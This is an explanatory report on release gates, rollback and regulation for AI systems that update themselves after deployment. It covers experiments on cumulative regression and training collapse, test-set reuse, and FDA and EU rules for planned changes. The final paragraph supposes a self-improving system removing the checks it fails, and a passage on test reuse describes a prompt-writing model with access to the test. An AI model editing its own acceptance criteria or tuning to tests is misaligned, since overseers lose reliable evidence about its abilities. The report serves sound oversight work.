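Suppose an assistant answers 70% of questions about a new product correctly and refuses 90% of dangerous requests. An update raises its score on product questions to 74% but lowers refusals to 88%. The average of the two scores rises from 80% to 81%, so a rule based only on the average would accept the update. Adding a condition that no protected score, such as the refusal rate, may fall by more than 1 point would cause the rule to reject it.

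Weighting the scores by how often each kind of request occurs would hide the loss even more, because dangerous requests are rare. A separate minimum refusal rate for dangerous requests works because no gain elsewhere can make up for falling below it. But reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 dangerous requests per version, if each version gets its own random sample.

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, describe many existing gates with two conditions. An update passes if

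average gain ≥ τ, and s_c ≥ a_c − η for every ability c.

Here τ is the smallest gain worth accepting, s_c is the new version's measured score on ability c, a_c is a reference score, and η is the permitted loss.

The choice of reference score makes a large difference over time. Suppose the permitted loss is 2 points and a_c is always the current version's score. The update above passes, and the next one can lower refusals from 88% to 86%. After ten such updates, the assistant refuses only 70% of dangerous requests, although each one stayed within the permitted loss. If a_c stays at the original 90%, the second update fails.

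Hamm and Zhang prove that if the reference stays fixed at the starting score, no ability falls more than η + 2ε below its true starting level, where ε is the largest error in any measured score. The error counts twice because the starting score and the later score can both be wrong. With η = 2 and ε = 1, the limit is 4 points, however many updates the gate accepts. A stricter gate uses the best score so far as the reference, which also protects abilities gained along the way.

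One experiment tested five gates, or rules for deciding which updates to keep, on a small language model that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for six kinds of mathematics task. Each gate had 15 runs of 50 proposed rewrites. The table shows the average gain by the end and the number of runs in which at least one task's score was more than 20 points below its starting value.

| Gate | Average gain (points) | Large loss at some stage | Large loss at the end |
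|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise in the average | 44 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| A clear rise in the average | 40 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Clear rise, plus limits against the current version | 34 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Clear rise, plus limits against the starting version | 37 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Clear rise, plus limits against the best scores so far | 34 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

In one run, an update raised the average score from 39% to 61% but lowered the score on simple geometry from 29% to 8%. Later updates repaired all 13 large losses, so testing only the final version would not have shown any of them. In a system that updates during use, people would have been relying on the damaged versions before the repairs.

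Hamm and Zhang chose tasks that often conflicted, so such losses may be rarer elsewhere. Their runs were also too short to show small losses adding up, since each run that used the current version as its reference accepted only about four updates. In simulations with 300 proposals and strong conflict between abilities, the gate with the current version as its reference allowed a large loss in 20% to 58% of runs. The gates with a fixed starting reference or a best-so-far reference did so in fewer than 1%.

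The overall score for a single ability can also hide damage, as the problem-by-problem counts in self-training showed. *SAGE* (2026) therefore compares the old and updated models item by item, counts answers the update made wrong more heavily than those it corrected, and keeps the old model when the evidence is too weak. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that neither kind of gate protects an ability that nobody tests.

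### Rise and collapse in self-training

A gate also has to act at the right time. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing tests. In one long run, the share of problems it solved rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The type of problem never changed, so a switch between tasks can't explain the collapse. Lin attributes it to training that first sharpened useful habits and then narrowed the model to a few brittle ones. Penalising changes to the model did not prevent the collapse.

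Lin proposes describing a model by a vector of scores, c = (c₁, …, c_K), one for each ability. A training strategy changes c to c + δ, where δ lists its effect on every score. The gate uses a record of past effects to predict δ for each strategy. It chooses the strategy with the largest expected gain on the target ability, as long as no protected ability is too likely to fall by more than a set amount.

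In the main experiments, however, the gate used only one score. After each stage of 20 training steps, it compared the model's final score with its peak during that stage, and could then continue as before, try a shorter stage, or reject the training strategy. The results are therefore evidence about checking for collapse between stages, not about protecting several abilities at once. The table shows the share of problems solved after ten stages. With early stopping, each new stage starts from the best version saved in the previous stage and runs three steps longer than the previous stage took to peak.

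| Model size | No gate | Gate | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 4.9% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 11.8% | 13.8% | 22.2% |

The gate helped the smaller model in four of five paired runs, and the 95% confidence interval for its benefit was 0.4 to 8.9 points. For the larger model, the difference could easily be chance. In that model's ungated runs, the score collapsed around step 17 of 20, with about 78% of the drop typically happening in a single training step, so the stage was over by the time the gate could react. Switching the training algorithm to GRPO, a related form of reinforcement learning, gave the larger model a score of 20.7% without a gate.

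Even with the gate, training did not clearly improve the larger model. In a separate comparison over five stages, it solved 25.0% of problems before any training, 12.3% after training without the gate and 20.0% after training with it, so rejecting every update would have given the best result. On another set of Python problems, the model scored 41.5% without the gate and 26.8% with it, so the gate helped in the first comparison but hurt in the second.

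There is slight evidence that tracking more than one score would help. Lin compared four pairs of finished models on Python and C++, and in one pair the model that was better at Python was worse at C++. A gate based only on Python scores would have picked that model.

### Why test sets wear out

Every gate that decides which updates to keep relies on a test, and repeated use makes the test less reliable. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%, and a developer tries 100 updates that leave it unchanged. On a test of 400 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 2 points. If the updates' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 85%. A developer who keeps that version will report a 5-point gain that doesn't exist. Later updates can then build on a version that happened to suit those 400 questions.

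Hamm and Zhang measured this effect by using a gate to choose among 100 proposed prompts. With ten test questions for each kind of task, the gain on the test was 4.6 points larger than the gain on new questions, even though the model that wrote the prompts had no access to the test. When the model did have access, the gap grew to 6.8 points. With 40 questions for each task, the gap was about 1 point and could have been chance.

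A simple correction is to demand stronger evidence when more updates are tested. If 100 useless updates each have a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass by luck. Lowering that chance to 0.05% keeps the probability that any of them passes at or below 5%. But this assumes that nobody designs later updates using the results of earlier tests.

Fresh questions for every decision avoid that problem, at a high price. A cheaper method reuses the questions but reveals only whether each update passed. The people or programs proposing updates then learn very little about the test. If a gate makes T decisions and accepts at most k updates, there are no more than (T + 1)^k possible histories of acceptances, and the statistics can allow for all of them. To measure K abilities in m versions at each decision, with every error below ε and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the developer needs

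n = [k ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)] / (2ε²)

questions for each ability.

Suppose a developer tests six abilities, compares two versions at a time, and makes 300 decisions, ten of which accept an update. If the scores are kept secret, a 95% guarantee that errors stay below 5 points takes about 13,800 questions per ability. Using fresh questions for each decision would take about 2,400 per ability each time, or 713,000 per ability in total. These are worst-case figures, and much smaller tests often work in practice.

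None of these corrections helps if the world changes. A statistically perfect test on last year's inputs measures performance on last year's inputs.

### Shadow running and rollback

Shadow running tests an update on current inputs. Both versions process each real request, but users see only the old version's answer. Reviewers can concentrate on the disagreements, which number 3,000 if the versions differ on 3% of 100,000 requests. Running both versions roughly doubles the computation, and it doesn't show what would have happened if the system had acted on the new version's answers. If a new controller would have turned a robot left but the old one turned it right, the recording contains only what happened after the right turn.

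A small live trial can show whether an update is worth keeping while limiting the damage if it isn't. Suppose an update harms 2% of requests in a service that handles 100,000 a day. A full release would harm 2,000 requests on the first day, while a release to 1% of users would harm about 20. However, a small trial can miss rare problems.

*Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends that medical software have clear version records, staged releases where appropriate, and rules set in advance for when to stop or roll back an update. Setting these rules early matters because people are slow to abandon an update they like. Rolling back also takes time. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

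A rollback must restore everything that changed. If an agent wrote harmful lessons into its memory, restoring only its old weights leaves the lessons in place. A rollback also cannot recall a sent email or reverse a wrong medical decision.

Lin's experiments show why it helps to save versions of a model during training. After 20 more training steps, a model restarted from the version saved at the peak solved 81% of problems, while one restarted from a collapsed version solved none. Each result came from one run. The regular resets in test-time adaptation are a crude kind of rollback, since they restore the original model whether or not anything has gone wrong.

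### Exploring without serious harm

Some systems have to try new actions to learn, and trying them can do harm. Safe reinforcement learning covers several methods for limiting that harm, and each depends on an assumption about what will stay the same.

One common method maximises average reward while keeping average harm below a limit. This permits some harmful episodes as long as there aren't too many, and a system may exceed the limit while it is still learning.

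Other methods use old records to judge a new policy before anyone tries it. Hamm and Zhang compare their own gate with two of these, high-confidence policy improvement and Seldonian algorithms, which release a policy only if it probably meets a required standard. Old records can replace a trial if the analyst reweights them. Suppose a delivery company sent its van over a mountain pass on 10% of days and along the main road on the rest, and a new policy would use the pass on 50% of days. Each recorded day on the pass then counts five times, and each day on the main road counts 0.56 times.

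This calculation needs records of every action the new policy might take. It also assumes that future days will resemble the recorded ones, so a wetter climate with more landslides would invalidate it. The confidence limit usually depends on the worst possible loss, so it fails if designers underestimate that loss.

A shield, by contrast, checks each action before the system takes it and blocks any that a model of the physical world predicts to be dangerous. A van moving at speed v with braking strength b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a braking strength of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres, so a shield that always keeps 12 metres clear looks safe. If ice halves the braking strength, the van needs 20 metres and would hit an obstacle 12 metres ahead, even though the shield followed its rule.

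The same shield will also pass in a simulator that leaves out ice. A small trial in real conditions can reveal the mistake if ice appears then and a crash at trial speed does little damage.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators usually approve one version of a product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates medical devices at one point in time and generally requires a new application for significant changes. A 2022 law allows an exception. Manufacturers can describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan" in their application, then make those changes without applying again.

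The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan list specific changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. This nonbinding guidance closely resembles the gates described above. It recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the original and the latest one, to guard against losses that accumulate over successive updates. It also recommends that they keep test data away from developers, explain how they will avoid bias if they reuse the data, and not implement an update that fails the criteria.

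In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software detects almost as many real emergencies as the original version. If the retrained software can also predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan didn't cover it.

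In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from scans. The update added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as inputs. The plan required evidence that neither of two accuracy measures had fallen by more than 10 points. On the same 300 patients, the new version recognised 37 of the 83 people with the disease, compared with 34 for the old version, and correctly cleared three more of the 217 people without it.

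The update passed, but the improvement could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of cases recognised ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1, so the decision would have been in doubt if the largest allowed loss had been 1 point instead of 10. The update was also trained on the same group of patients as the first version, so it shows that a manufacturer can change a device under a plan, but it doesn't show that the device learned from use. The old version remains as a fallback for patients without a lung capacity measurement.

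Such plans are still uncommon. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%.

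These counts are hard to reconcile, perhaps partly because public records are inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026. For nine of them, the FDA's database and the device's summary did not match.

A plan can include updates the software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency says it will consider such plans but regards them as more complex, and it suggests firm limits on what the software may change. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt. It is unclear whether any authorised device now updates itself without human review. The public summaries of radiology plans omit continuous monitoring and the conditions that would trigger retraining,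 so they can't be used to settle the question.

The EU's AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment are exempt. The Act doesn't say how detailed that description must be, so a provider can't be sure how much learning the exemption covers.

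Under Article 15 of the Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs affect the system's later inputs. The Act calls these effects feedback loops. For example, a system might recommend fewer scans for patients from one district. Doctors would then find less disease there, and the system could learn from those records that the district needs even fewer scans.

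These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### What strict gates cost

Testing takes time, and a shift may not last. If an update would add 4 points of accuracy for ten weeks, spending the first three weeks on tests loses 30% of the benefit. A hospital might accept that delay for a diagnostic tool, but spam can change so quickly that a filter's updates could always be out of date by the time they were released.

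Gates can also reject good updates because the evidence is too weak. When Hamm and Zhang required enough evidence for their full guarantees to hold but had only 100 test questions per ability, their gates accepted one update in 18,000 simulated runs. With moderate conflict between abilities, the gate with a fixed starting reference achieved 42% of the gain possible with perfect measurements when it had 1,200 questions per ability, and 86% when it had 20,000.

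Less strict gates can be a reasonable compromise. In an experiment that began with an already good prompt, accepting any measured gain let the true average fall by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs. Requiring a gain of at least one standard error, a measure of the gain's uncertainty, prevented all those falls and kept nearly all of the improvement (3.4 points instead of 3.7). Requiring two standard errors cut the improvement to 1.3 points, and two of the ten runs accepted no updates.

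More data can't help when every useful update makes some protected ability worse. A gate that permits no such loss will reject all of these updates, however strongly the new data support them. The developer has to decide whether the old ability is still worth protecting.

The old test may also be wrong. If psychiatrists revise the criteria for a disorder, a model that learns the new criteria will lose points on a test labelled under the old ones, and a per-ability limit will reject the correct update. Someone has to revise the test, but a system that could do so itself might remove the checks it fails. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore proposes that the program suggesting updates may never edit the acceptance criteria, and that no update may be accepted based on out-of-date tests alone.
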